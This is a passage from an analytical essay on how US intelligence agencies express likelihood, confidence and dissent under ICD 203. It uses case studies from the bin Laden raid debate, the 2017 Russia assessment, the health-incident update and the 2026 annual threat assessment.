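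The Iran estimate, which predates this rule, contains several sentences of the kind ODNI wanted to stop. In one, the agencies assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a nuclear weapon. In *Estimative Language, Then and Now*, the arms control specialist Lewis (2008) asked how evidence that deserves little confidence could make something probable rather than just plausible. He suspected that such wording mostly gave officials a "permission slip" to disregard the estimate.

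Today analysts would have to write something like "Iran probably has imported some weapons-usable material. We have low confidence in this judgment because our sources are few and indirect." This makes it easier to see that there are two ratings and leaves room for a reason, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question.

The rule also leaves analysts free to give a confidence level and no likelihood at all. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print* (2008), picked out the judgment, made with high confidence, that Iran "will not be technically capable" of producing enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015. Taken literally, "will not" is a statement of certainty about the future. Wheaton, who taught intelligence analysis, tried three readings of "high confidence" and rejected each:

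- It could describe how sure the analysts felt. But analysts learn in training that people grow more certain as they gather information, even after they have stopped growing more accurate.
- It could be another word for "very likely". But the Council had a separate scale for likelihood.
- It could work like the margin of error in an opinion poll. But a margin of error needs a number to surround, and the judgment has none.

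Wheaton concluded that either he had misunderstood or the agencies did not know what they meant. He also recalled a student's thesis that checked about forty years of estimates against events. Statements with likelihood terms were right about 75 percent of the time, and statements worded as certainties only about 50 percent. If Wheaton remembered the figures correctly, readers of the old estimates should have trusted "will not" less than "probably will not". The wording may not have caused the difference, because analysts may have used certain language on harder questions.

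### How "moderate" became the usual answer

In a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024, researchers at the National Intelligence University traced the confusion to the 1950s. At first, analysts rated their confidence in numerical estimates, such as Soviet production figures in 1953, much as a statistician gives a margin of error. Later they applied the word "confidence" to judgments without settling what it meant there. Kent's 1964 article does not discuss confidence. In 1984 a committee on weapons and space systems drew up a "Confidence Level Table", but it matched expressions of likelihood to ranges of probability. Confidence levels became more common between 2000 and 2002, including in the Iraq estimate, but they still lacked clear definitions.

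ICD 203, which ODNI issued in 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain its basis, but did not define the term. The agencies wrote their own criteria. All put the quality of sources first, and some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, and whether someone might be deceiving them. A well-sourced judgment about a government known for deception could therefore receive "high" from one agency and "moderate" from another.

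Senior readers complained that they could not follow the confidence statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told writers for the Council and the President's Daily Brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements, and ODNI extended the rule to all the agencies in 2015. The arguments continued, and several agencies were still issuing new guidance in 2018. Years earlier, one analyst had suggested in an internal discussion that the agencies were trying to express "on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

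The university's researchers also noticed that most products seemed to use "moderate" by default, though they gave no count. Analysts have an incentive to do this, because after Iraq a "high" rating is embarrassing if the judgment turns out wrong, and readers may ignore a judgment rated "low". But if nearly every judgment gets the same rating, readers learn almost nothing from the rating about any one of them.

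The researchers described four options, which they called reinforce, refine, replace and do nothing. To reinforce the levels, the agencies would agree on common criteria and test them, with a real possibility of dropping them if the test failed. This would help only if the idea behind the levels is sound, and the researchers suspected it is not. To refine the levels, the agencies would rework that idea, because analysts had borrowed it from statistics without the formulas that gave it meaning there.

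Stephen Hadley, who was President George W. Bush's national security adviser, suggested to Treverton that a pie chart could serve as a replacement. Each slice would represent a question, sized by how much it matters, and would show how much the agencies know about it. So far, ODNI has taken the "do nothing" option in the common rules. Its amendments to ICD 203 since 2015 dealt with its ombuds office and annual training, and left the passage on confidence in place.

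### Three meanings of confidence

The most careful attempt to separate what the word covers is by Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*. They distinguish:

- *Reliability of available evidence*: how far the judgment rests on evidence about this case, as opposed to what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- *Range of reasonable opinion*: how far apart the probabilities are that informed people could defend.
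- *Responsiveness to new information*: how much the estimate is likely to move if analysts keep working, given the time and means they have.

The reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information often go together, but they don't have to. Climate scientists run detailed simulations that leave little room for guesswork, but different models give quite different results, so the evidence is reliable while the range of opinion is wide. Experts can only speculate about the chance of a war between the United States and China within a decade, and they disagree, but another month of study would hardly change anybody's estimate. Confidence in such an estimate is low in terms of reliability and range but high in terms of responsiveness.

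Friedman and Zeckhauser also object to criteria that count sources, because one decisive source can justify a firm judgment, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. The climate panel already asks its scientists to rate the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts separately, which covers two of the three.

A small calculation shows how two identical probabilities can differ in responsiveness. Suppose that analysts want to know how often a smuggling network's trucks carry weapons. A Beta distribution, the standard curve for beliefs about an unknown proportion, has two settings, *a* and *b*. The chance that the next truck carries weapons is:

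*a* / (*a* + *b*)

Roughly speaking, *a* counts the trucks with weapons that the analyst has already seen and *b* counts those without, and each new truck adds one to *a* or *b*. One analyst's belief is Beta(6, 4) and another's is Beta(60, 40). Then border guards search five more trucks and find no weapons:

| | Beta(6, 4) | Beta(60, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for the next truck | 6/10 = 60% | 60/100 = 60% |
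| Standard deviation of the belief | 15 points | 5 points |
| Chance after five trucks without weapons | 6/15 = 40% | 60/105 ≈ 57% |

Under ICD 203, both analysts would have begun with "likely", but the same five searches move the first to "unlikely" and leave the second at "likely". An officer who must decide at once whether to stop the next truck should treat the two 60 percent estimates alike, but one who can wait for five more searches has much more to gain from waiting if the estimate is the first analyst's. The model is simpler than most intelligence problems because it assumes a run of comparable trucks, whereas nobody can observe a hundred similar cases of whether a particular crown prince approved a particular operation.

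### Can a near-certain judgment deserve low confidence?

The researchers at the National Intelligence University used two invented countries to show which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. They wrote that it is plausible to judge that Sylvania "probably" will invade Freedonia tomorrow and to have moderate confidence in that judgment. They called it nonsensical to judge that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and to have low confidence in that judgment.

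They are right about the invasion. Countries seldom invade their neighbors on any given day, so an analyst with no evidence might put the chance at 1 percent. Now a source reports that the attack is set for the morning. Suppose that the chance is 99 percent if the source is good and stays at 1 percent if the source is worthless. If *r* is the chance that the source is good, the overall chance of an invasion is:

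0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*)

This reaches 95 percent, where "almost certainly" begins, only if *r* is at least about 96 percent, and an analyst who trusts a source that much does not have low confidence in it.

The example works because an invasion tomorrow is so unlikely to begin with. Even an analyst with no sources in Sylvania can reasonably make the opposite forecast, that it almost certainly will *not* invade tomorrow. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the similar case of a doctor who, before running any tests, tells a patient that a disease is very unlikely simply because it is rare. An analyst or doctor can be nearly certain despite poor evidence when the certainty comes from background knowledge.

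In 2007 Michael Hayden, then head of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at a site called al-Kibar. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount from Hayden's memoir that he had no doubt the reactor was part of a weapons program: "Of course it is." But his analysts could not find the other parts of such a program, such as a plant for extracting plutonium, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of striking first required an imminent threat, and he decided against an attack.

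If confidence means responsiveness, though, the university's researchers are nearly right in general. An earlier article, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser 2014), points out that analysts who expect their own estimate to fall should lower it now. It follows that an estimate near certainty can't also be very open to revision. An estimate of 97 percent, for example, has at most a 6 percent chance of later dropping to 50 percent or below, because a greater chance would pull the average under 97 percent even if the estimate rose to 100 percent in every other case.

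### Whether people use the distinctions

In 2016, Friedman and Zeckhauser tested their three meanings of confidence on 223 officers and officials at the National War College, where the US military sends people in mid-career. About a third were civilians from national security agencies. The participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to restrict air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. Each scenario gave a probability and one sentence on each meaning, and the researchers varied these details at random. In the hostage scenario, the chance that the hostages were in the compound was 60 or 75 percent, the analysts had little or a lot of reliable evidence, they disagreed a lot or hardly at all, and they did or did not think further work could change their assessment.

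All three kinds of confidence affected the answers, separately from the probability. Greater disagreement and greater openness to revision both reduced support for acting. Weak evidence probably did too, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The table shows how strongly participants agreed, on a seven-point scale, that decision-makers should gather more information first:

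| | Estimate could change with more work | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree a lot | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts hardly disagree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when further work could change the estimate, whether or not the analysts agreed. Disagreement alone made many of them want to wait even when further work could not change it. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule, but it is hard to see what waiting would achieve in the second case, since the analysts had just told participants that they did not expect to learn much. The disagreement may simply have made people uneasy.

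In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 people recruited online to forecast events such as Hillary Clinton's election or a new gun control law. Each person answered ten questions. After giving a probability, they rated how much reliable information they could cite for it, how far reasonable people might differ, and how much further study might change their own answer.

They gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time. The differences were also systematic. For instance, people thought their forecasts about the gun law were unusually unlikely to change, and said they had unusually little evidence on whether al-Qaeda's leader would be killed or captured that year. So people with no training can tell the three apart. The experiment did not test whether their ratings were correct, for example by checking whether the forecasts they called unlikely to change stayed the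 same.

Both experiments used plain sentences, so they support telling readers that "the analysts disagree" or that "more work could change this". They don't show that readers would get the same information from "moderate confidence".

### The bin Laden compound

In the spring of 2011, President Obama's advisers debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to the journalist Mark Bowden, whose account Friedman and Zeckhauser summarize, the head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance at 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. Most others were near 80 percent, and a few were as low as 40 or 30 percent. Bowden wrote of people's "confidence level", and James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, spoke of percentages of confidence, but each figure was one adviser's estimate of the probability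 that bin Laden was there. Obama later complained that he had received "not more certainty but more confusion".

The advisers' figures did contain information about confidence, since the range from 30 to 95 percent shows how widely their opinions varied. They disagreed about how reliable circumstantial evidence was. Morell told the president that everyone had seen the same intelligence, but the counterterrorism officials had recently had a run of successes, while his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of that kind of evidence.

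Friedman and Zeckhauser would have given the president one number. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent is 69 percent, but they would have given the lowest estimate less weight because it came from a team ordered to be skeptical. Averaging makes sense only when everyone has the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start by putting the chance of war at 5 percent. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. If the two discoveries are independent, an analyst who knew of both should put the chance at about 84 percent, far above either estimate.

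They also believe that Obama settled on 50 percent. Friedman said in a 2014 interview on WUSF that by calling it a coin flip, the president had in effect given most weight to the least credible estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities*, an essay on the website of the economist John Kay, argues instead that Obama was not offering 50 percent as an estimate, citing his complaint about probabilities that "disguised uncertainty". That seems at least as likely, because a president who says "it's 50-50" may just mean that nobody knows and he has to decide anyway.

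In the same interview, Friedman recommended giving a single weighted probability and a separate statement of confidence. With all three meanings spelled out, the briefing might have been: "We put the chance at about 70 percent. The evidence is circumstantial. Our individual estimates run from 30 to 95 percent. We don't expect to learn much more in the next month." The last sentence probably mattered most, and the label "moderate confidence" alone would have left it out. When officials first told Obama about the compound in 2010, he asked them to look for more information. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to do so, and every week of delay gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance and leave.

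### Acting now or waiting

In their 2014 article, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that confidence adds nothing to a well-formed probability when someone must choose now. Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble from one of two urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. If you don't know which urn is which, your chance of winning is 60 percent, the same as with a single urn that you know is 60 percent red. Likewise, an estimate of "between 40 and 80 percent", with no reason to favor any part of the range, should lead to the same choice as "60 percent".

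Most people don't behave like this. The economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that they would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever color wins the prize. As a judgment about probability, this is inconsistent, because it implies that red and black each have less than an even chance in the unknown urn.

Readers of intelligence risk counting the same weakness twice. An analyst who has a doubtful source should already have lowered the probability because of it, perhaps from "very likely" to "likely". A reader who sees "likely, with low confidence" and decides that the event probably won't happen has lowered the probability again. People can make the same mistake with the "low confidence" judgments on the origin of COVID-19 or in the leaked report on bomb damage to Iran's nuclear sites.

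The reply, which Friedman and Zeckhauser make themselves, is that decision-makers can often wait, and that confidence should tell them whether to. They describe three situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70 percent today but in which the estimate might move differently over the next month. To compare them, suppose that a raid that finds him is worth +1, a raid that misses him −1, and no raid 0. Raiding now is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in every case. The last column shows how much a president gains by waiting a month and raiding only if the odds still favor it:

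| Situation | Estimate in a month | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No new information to come | 60%, 70% or 80%, equally likely | 0 |
| Some new information | 80% (chance 75%), 50% (chance 20%) or 0% (chance 5%) | 0.05 |
| Possibly decisive information | 100% (chance 35%), 70% (chance 50%) or 0% (chance 15%) | 0.15 |

If no new information is coming, the president would order the raid in a month anyway, so waiting gains nothing. In the other two situations, the gain equals the chance of finding out in time that bin Laden isn't there. The president still has to weigh that gain against the risk that bin Laden leaves in the meantime. A likelihood term can't convey any of this, since all three situations are "likely". "Moderate confidence" can't either, unless the analysts explain what might change their minds and how soon.

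By 2018 Friedman and Zeckhauser had added a second reason to report confidence. Governments have to justify the harm they do, and many people think it wrong to harm someone on a hunch, even if it is probably correct. Courts exclude hearsay for much the same reason. Bush's decision on al-Kibar fits this reasoning, though he also had little reason to hurry, because the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb.

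Confidence levels are also useful because many probabilities are poorly estimated. The officials in Friedman's later survey were badly overconfident, and an analyst with thin evidence may not have lowered the estimate far enough. If so, a reader who discounts a low-confidence judgment is correcting an error, not counting the weakness of the evidence twice. An agency could test this by scoring its forecasts separately at each confidence level. If events it called "likely" with low confidence happened as often as those it called "likely" with high confidence, readers who had to act at once would have no reason to discount the low-confidence forecasts.

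## Sources, dissent and independence: the rest of the standard

The rules on likelihood and confidence make up only one of the nine "tradecraft standards" in ICD 203. ODNI expects every analytic product to meet all nine, as far as its purpose, sources and deadline allow. Analysts must:

1. Describe how good their sources are, including the age of the information, the source's access and motives, and the chance that someone is deceiving them.
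2. Express and explain uncertainty.
3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations.
5. Explain what the analysis means for the people who will use it.
6. Argue clearly, and acknowledge significant information on the other side.
7. State whether a major judgment has changed, and tell readers about significant differences between agencies.
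8. Make the most accurate judgment they can, without avoiding hard questions for fear of being wrong.
9. Use charts, maps and other visuals where they help.

Analysts should also name indicators, which are developments that would change the judgment if detected. An analyst who thinks a country is not preparing for war might name a recall of reservists. Indicators are especially useful to readers without clearances, who can watch for some of them in the news.

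ODNI's ICD 203 has no separate rules for public versions of assessments. When officials remove sources and methods from a document, they also remove most of the source descriptions, and readers cannot check how well it distinguishes evidence from judgment when most of the evidence is missing. Alternatives, indicators, changes of view and dissents usually reveal much less about sources and methods, so agencies could publish them more often than they do.

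The January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election and the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) show how much of the standard a public assessment can meet. The second covers the unexplained symptoms, often called Havana syndrome, that US officials and their relatives have reported since 2016.

| | Russia, 2017 | Health incidents, 2025 |
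|---|---|---|
| Sources | A general note on kinds of source | Broad categories, such as "sensitive intelligence reporting" |
| Alternatives | None | Four ways the analysis could be wrong |
| Indicators | None in the key judgments | None as such, but a list of what the agencies will keep investigating |
| Change of view | Confidence had risen since election day | Two agencies had changed their views since 2023 |
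| Disagreement | One named agency had lower confidence | Two unnamed agencies gave different likelihoods |
| Key to the terms | An annex | None |

### The 2017 assessment of Russian interference

The US Intelligence Community told readers that the public version had the same conclusions as the classified one but left out some of the supporting information. The National Security Agency had lower confidence that Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, "aspired" to help Donald Trump win, and this was the clearest sign in the public text that one judgment was weaker than the others.

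The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) gives the reason for this. The assessment's first draft listed three Russian goals: to undermine faith in US democracy, to damage Hillary Clinton and to help Trump. Several good sources supported the first two, and everyone at the drafting meeting accepted high confidence in them. The finding about helping Trump relied mainly on one highly classified CIA report, which most participants first saw at that meeting or just before it. A senior CIA officer said of a key clause in the report that "five people read it five ways". The National Security Agency and a few others objected to "high confidence", so the drafters separated this finding from the other two.

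The CIA's reviewers later agreed with the National Security Agency that "high" was not justified. They also found that the assessment explored no alternatives and left out some credible reporting that Putin cared less about who won.

Public readers could not have worked this out from the note on sources. According to the note, insights into Russian views of "key US players" came from "multiple corroborating sources". That may well have been true of the assessment as a whole, but it was a poor description of the evidence for its most disputed finding. A general note on sources can therefore mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate.

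The Senate Intelligence Committee's earlier review, *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* (2020), was more favorable. It reported no significant tradecraft problems and called the differing confidence levels "justified and properly represented". The two reviews also differ over the Steele dossier, a set of unverified claims about Trump and Russia. The senators found that the agencies had not used it to support any judgment, while the CIA's reviewers pointed out that the classified text referred to a summary of the dossier in its list of support for the "aspired" finding. The agency heads had added a disclaimer that the material played no part in the conclusions, but readers will naturally take an item listed under a judgment as support for it.

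The CIA's reviewers nevertheless called the overall assessment "defensible" and praised much of its sourcing. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director who had ordered the review, did not mention this when he released it, according to The Japan Times. He wrote on X that officials under President Obama had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". The CIA (2025) said that experienced career staff had carried out the review and that Ratcliffe was releasing it to promote objectivity and transparency.

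### The 2025 update on health incidents

In 2023 most of the agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible for the reported health incidents. By January 2025 five of the seven participating agencies still held that view. Three had moderate confidence in it and two had "moderate-to-high" confidence, which is not one of the three usual levels.

The other two agencies had changed their judgments. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new kind of weapon to harm a small number of the people affected. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had *developed* such a weapon, but still thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents. It would therefore be inaccurate to report that both agencies suspected an attack. Both had low confidence in their judgments.

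"Very unlikely" stops at 20 percent and "roughly even chance" starts at 45, so the agency that suspected an attack was at least 25 points away from the majority. How far the two agencies had moved is less clear. An intelligence official quoted by VOA described a "subtle" shift from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance", which could mean a move from 44 percent to 46 or from 21 percent to 54. The White House seemed to take the change more seriously, and its spokesperson said the update reinforced the need for further research.

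The National Intelligence Council explained that the two dissenting agencies were swayed by new reporting that foreign weapons research was making progress. According to the Miami Herald, an official told reporters that both agencies agreed no intelligence linked a foreign actor to any specific incident. Readers could therefore see that the dissent was based on what an adversary might be able to do, not on evidence of an attack.

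In 2025 nobody outside government could see which two agencies were dissenting, or tell whether they included the specialists in microwave weapons. When the Air Force disagreed about Iraq's drones in 2002, by contrast, readers of the estimate could take its knowledge of aircraft into account.

The Council did better on alternatives. With help from analysts who had never worked on the subject, it described four ways it could be wrong: a covert operation might have escaped detection, an adversary might have made a scientific breakthrough by ignoring Western ethical limits, important symptoms might have been hidden among common ones, or early incidents with natural causes might have inspired an adversary to build a harassment device. It gave no probabilities, but readers can compare these alternatives with any evidence that emerges later.

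Some members of Congress rejected the intelligence community's assessments. A month before the update, Crawford (2024), who chaired the House subcommittee that oversees the CIA, wrote in *Investigating the Intelligence Community’s Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* that the 2023 assessment "lacked analytic integrity". After the update, the House Intelligence Committee published a statement from the leader of its investigation that a foreign adversary was likely responsible for several of the roughly 300 reported cases. Members of that committee can see classified material, so the public had to decide which group of insiders to believe without seeing what either had read.

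### Product reviews and the ombuds

Readers who cannot check an assessment themselves have to rely on people inside the intelligence agencies to do it. ODNI requires every agency to evaluate its own products against the nine standards and report on the results each year. ODNI's Deputy Director for Mission Integration also runs reviews across all the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress.

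Reviewers use a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not published. According to van Gelder, whose research group, the SWARM Project, tested the scale, two raters score a product from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard except accuracy. They agree on a result, and a third rater checks it. For accuracy, raters mark judgments as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned". These labels seem to describe how plainly an analyst stated a judgment, not whether it came true, so a report could get top marks and still be wrong.

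The SWARM researchers found that individuals using the scale often disagreed, but the combined scores of three independent raters were reasonably consistent. This is encouraging because ODNI's procedure also uses three people, although two of them confer. Some raters worried that the scale encouraged box-ticking. A tired reviewer can confirm that a report labels some statements as assumptions without checking whether the report has identified the important ones. In another study, the group's own experts judged reports using a different method and reached broadly similar results. Nobody has published a test on real intelligence reports reviewed by the agencies' own staff.

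Reviews also happen only if someone is willing to start them. The CIA routinely reviews its past work on controversial subjects, but according to officers involved at the time, it did not review the 2017 assessment because the subject was too politically sensitive.

Analysts who suspect bias or political pressure can go to ODNI's analytic ombuds, who can advise them in confidence, arbitrate and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, the ombuds also headed the group responsible for analytic standards under an earlier version of ICD 203. An analyst who thought that group had let a biased report through would have had to complain to the person who ran it.

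ODNI has since barred the ombuds from holding any other post there. The ombuds still reports to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, who runs the product reviews and works for the Director. The directive calls for the ombuds to operate independently but provides no fixed term, protection against dismissal, or power to correct or withdraw a product.

### Dismissals, cuts and retractions

The arrangement came under strain in 2025 over the Council's finding that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had asserted the opposite in March, when he invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of the gang. In its memo of 7 April, the Council also judged that the government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang. The FBI partly dissented because its analysts believed some Venezuelan officials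 had helped gang members migrate.

Emails that reached the press in May showed that the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director, had asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. The Council kept its conclusion, and Gabbard dismissed its two leaders that month, shortly after the memo became public. Her office said the dismissals were part of an effort to end the politicization of intelligence. The timing supports the critics' explanation but does not prove it. Either way, analysts could see that the people responsible for an unwelcome judgment had lost their posts.

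In August Gabbard revoked the security clearances of 37 people, accusing them of politicizing or leaking intelligence. One of them, who had served for 41 years, writes in The Steady State's *Purged by Tweet* (2026) of learning about the decision from a friend's email and never receiving a specific allegation. The writer believes the purpose was to frighten those still in their jobs. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) likewise argues that dismissals and lost clearances are teaching intelligence officers to keep quiet.

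Gabbard resigned in 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing official with little background in national security, became acting Director. Pulte cut staff in four rounds and declassified thousands of documents about alleged foreign interference in the 2020 election, according to the Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday* (2026). Pulte said he had "right sized" the office. The Record's *Senate confirms Clayton as intel chief after delays* (2026) put the last round of cuts at 30 percent, on top of the 40 percent Gabbard claimed.

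Republicans in Congress welcomed this, arguing that lawmakers had meant ODNI to be small. They have a point, since a small office can be as independent as a large one. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) argues that the office has lost rigor and political neutrality as well as effectiveness. After the vote to confirm Jay Clayton as Director, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had "serious reservations" about whether Clayton would stand up to political pressure.

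The declassified documents contained details of Chinese intelligence gathering on American voters and of debates among analysts, but they did not undercut the agencies' findings on the 2020 election, according to *Trump stretches declassified China intelligence into broader 2020 election claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Analysts are supposed to record their disagreements, but they may hesitate if politicians can later publish the record to discredit the result.

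In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that Ratcliffe, invoking the standards themselves, had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 products for poor tradecraft and a lack of political independence. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members the president appoints, had identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds. *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (Lyngaas, 2026) reported that the agency released three of them, one each from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. The three dealt with LGBT activists in the Middle East, women in white violent extremism, and contraception during the pandemic.

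In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), a statement from his office, Sen. Mark Warner objected that intelligence professionals should make such decisions. Stabile, a researcher at American University, examined the report on women and extremism and found its analysis strong. Outsiders can dispute the quality of the analysis only in the three reports they can read. For the other 16, they have to take the word of an administration that was judging work done largely under its predecessors.

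Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* points out that all this happened without any change in the relevant laws. The nine standards also remained in force.

### Reading silence

Congress could enforce the standard instead, because the president cannot dismiss its members. Senators interviewed the people who wrote the 2017 assessment and examined the intelligence behind it. But lawmakers depend on the agencies for material. According to Banco and Landay, they briefly stopped receiving reports from Gabbard's office after the US strikes on Iran in June 2025, and again after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January 2026. Gabbard's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

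When dissent becomes risky, a reader learns less from its absence. Suppose that at least one agency disagrees with 30 percent of joint judgments. If dissenters put their disagreement on record nine times out of ten, the share of apparently unanimous judgments that hide a disagreement is:

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.70) ≈ 4%

If they have become cautious and do so only two times out of ten, the share is:

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.70) ≈ 26%

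The figures are invented, but they show how the same words, "all agencies agree", can become much weaker evidence without any change in the rules. The same problem arises when an AI developer can dismiss the evaluators who test its models.

Judgments that displease the people in charge are more credible, because nobody had a career reason to write them. The Venezuela memo is one example. Another is the CIA's 2025 review, which called the Russia assessment "defensible" even though the agency's director, Ratcliffe, wanted to discredit it. The review's criticism of the "high confidence" rating suited him, so it needs outside support. It has some, because the National Security Agency raised the same objection in 2016, before Trump took office.

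## The annual public threat assessment

Congress requires the annual threat assessment to be published, whereas most published intelligence judgments come out because someone in government chose to release them. The requirement is in section 617 of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which appears after the *National intelligence strategy* provision in the U.S. Code. By the first Monday in February each year, the Director of National Intelligence, in coordination with the heads of the agencies, must send the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers an unclassified assessment of worldwide threats to US national security. If the committees ask, the Director must testify about it in public, and a closed hearing can follow immediately to cover anything secret.

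Congress left the content almost entirely to the Director. The law doesn't list the threats to cover or require likelihood terms, confidence levels or dissents. It does restrict the classified annex, which the Director may add "only for the protection of intelligence sources and methods". That wording doesn't mention information that is dangerous in itself, such as a way of making a pathogen. But the law doesn't stop the Director from omitting a subject from both the assessment and the annex.

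### How the 2026 edition came about

In 2026 the deadline fell on 2 February, but ODNI published the assessment on 18 March (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). The assessment covered information available up to 14 March, when the United States and Israel had been at war with Iran for two weeks. If ODNI had met the deadline, the public might have had the agencies' view of Iran's nuclear program almost four weeks before the war began.

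The National Intelligence Council prepared the assessment with all the agencies and "the wider U.S. Government", a phrase the foreword does not explain. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) promised readers "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished intelligence" on the most direct and serious threats, mainly over the coming year. The foreword also describes border enforcement as especially successful "due to President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border". This causal claim carries no likelihood term. The analysts were more careful about causes elsewhere, writing, for example, that counterterrorism operations and tighter borders had "probably" led al-Qaeda and ISIS to rely more on recruiting people already in the United States.

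Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators that the assessment followed the priorities in the president's National Security Strategy, so it begins with drugs, gangs and migration. The order of the chapters is therefore not necessarily the analysts' ranking of dangers.

The president's priorities may also have affected what the agencies left out. Senator Mark Warner said at the hearing that this was the first annual threat assessment since 2017 with nothing about foreign attempts to influence American elections. He said the 2025 edition had covered the subject at a high level. The 2026 edition lists "disinformation and influence operations" among Russia's tools but doesn't mention US elections. According to the transcript in Rev's *Senate Intelligence Hearing on 3/18/26* (2026), Gabbard did not answer yes or no when Warner asked whether there was a foreign threat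 to that year's midterms. She replied that the assessment matched the president's priorities and that the agencies remained focused on any intelligence about such threats.

The passage on Tren de Aragua has a similar gap. It describes the gang's extortion and murders but doesn't address whether Venezuela's former government directed it, the question on which the Council had contradicted the president a year earlier. The omission may be innocent, since the question mattered less after US forces captured Venezuela's president in January. Still, someone who read only the 2026 edition would not know that the agencies had ever reached a judgment on this.

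### Seventy graded judgments in two bands

These are the totals for words that express likelihood in the 2026 edition. The figure for "likely" leaves out three uses in comparisons, such as "the most likely terrorist attack scenario".

| Term | Whole assessment | Section on weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 37 | 8 |
| Likely | 21 | 0 |
| Almost certainly | 12 | 0 |
| Could | 15 | 2 |
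| May | about 12 | 3 |

ODNI treats "probably" and "likely" as equivalents, both meaning 55 to 80 percent, so 58 of the 70 graded judgments fall in that band. The other 12 are in the top band. The analysts never used "very likely", "roughly even chance", or any term for a less-than-even chance.

Although a list of threats can reasonably leave out most improbable ones, some, such as a large biological attack, are serious because of the harm they would do. If a document has no words for low probabilities, readers can't learn from it how unlikely these threats are. When the analysts wanted to reassure readers, they usually described intentions instead, writing, for instance, that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. From that, readers can't tell whether the agencies put the chance of an invasion that year at 2 percent or 20 percent.

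The analysts also mixed the two sets of terms, which ODNI discourages. They wrote, for example, that the Huthis in Yemen and Shia militias in Iraq "probably remain resilient and are likely to continue" threatening US interests. The 2026 edition lacks the disclaimer that ODNI requires when the terms are mixed, and it has no key to the terms. It also gives no confidence levels and records no disagreement between agencies on any subject.

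For a few figures, the analysts gave both a range and the likelihood that the true number lies within it, which they could have done more often. They wrote, for example, that al-Qaeda "probably has between 15,000 and 28,000 members". But they projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, without giving an upper limit, a likelihood term or an explanation of how they arrived at the number.

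### Four sentences on weapons

The weapons section covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms in about two and a half pages. It often treats chemical and biological weapons together as "CBW". Four of its sentences show how much a careful reader can learn from the text.

The assessment states that adversary states "probably maintain offensive CBW programs in part because they perceive" that the United States and its allies have such capabilities. "Probably" could apply to the existence of the programs or to the reason for them. The next sentence refers to "these offensive programs" without qualification, so the analysts most likely meant that the programs exist and that fear of the United States is a probable motive. A hurried reader could just as easily conclude that the agencies consider the existence of any such programs only probable. The quoted sentence doesn't name the states or separate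 chemical programs from biological ones.

*China, North Korea and Russia "probably maintain the knowledge and capability"* to produce and use traditional biological pathogens and toxins. This sentence at least names countries and concerns only biology. It describes an ability, which is not the same as a stockpile or a plan. But one "probably" covers three countries. If the analysts meant that the whole statement has a 70 percent chance of being true, the chance for each country must be at least 70 percent. If they meant 70 percent for each country, and the three cases are independent, the chance that all three have the capability is:

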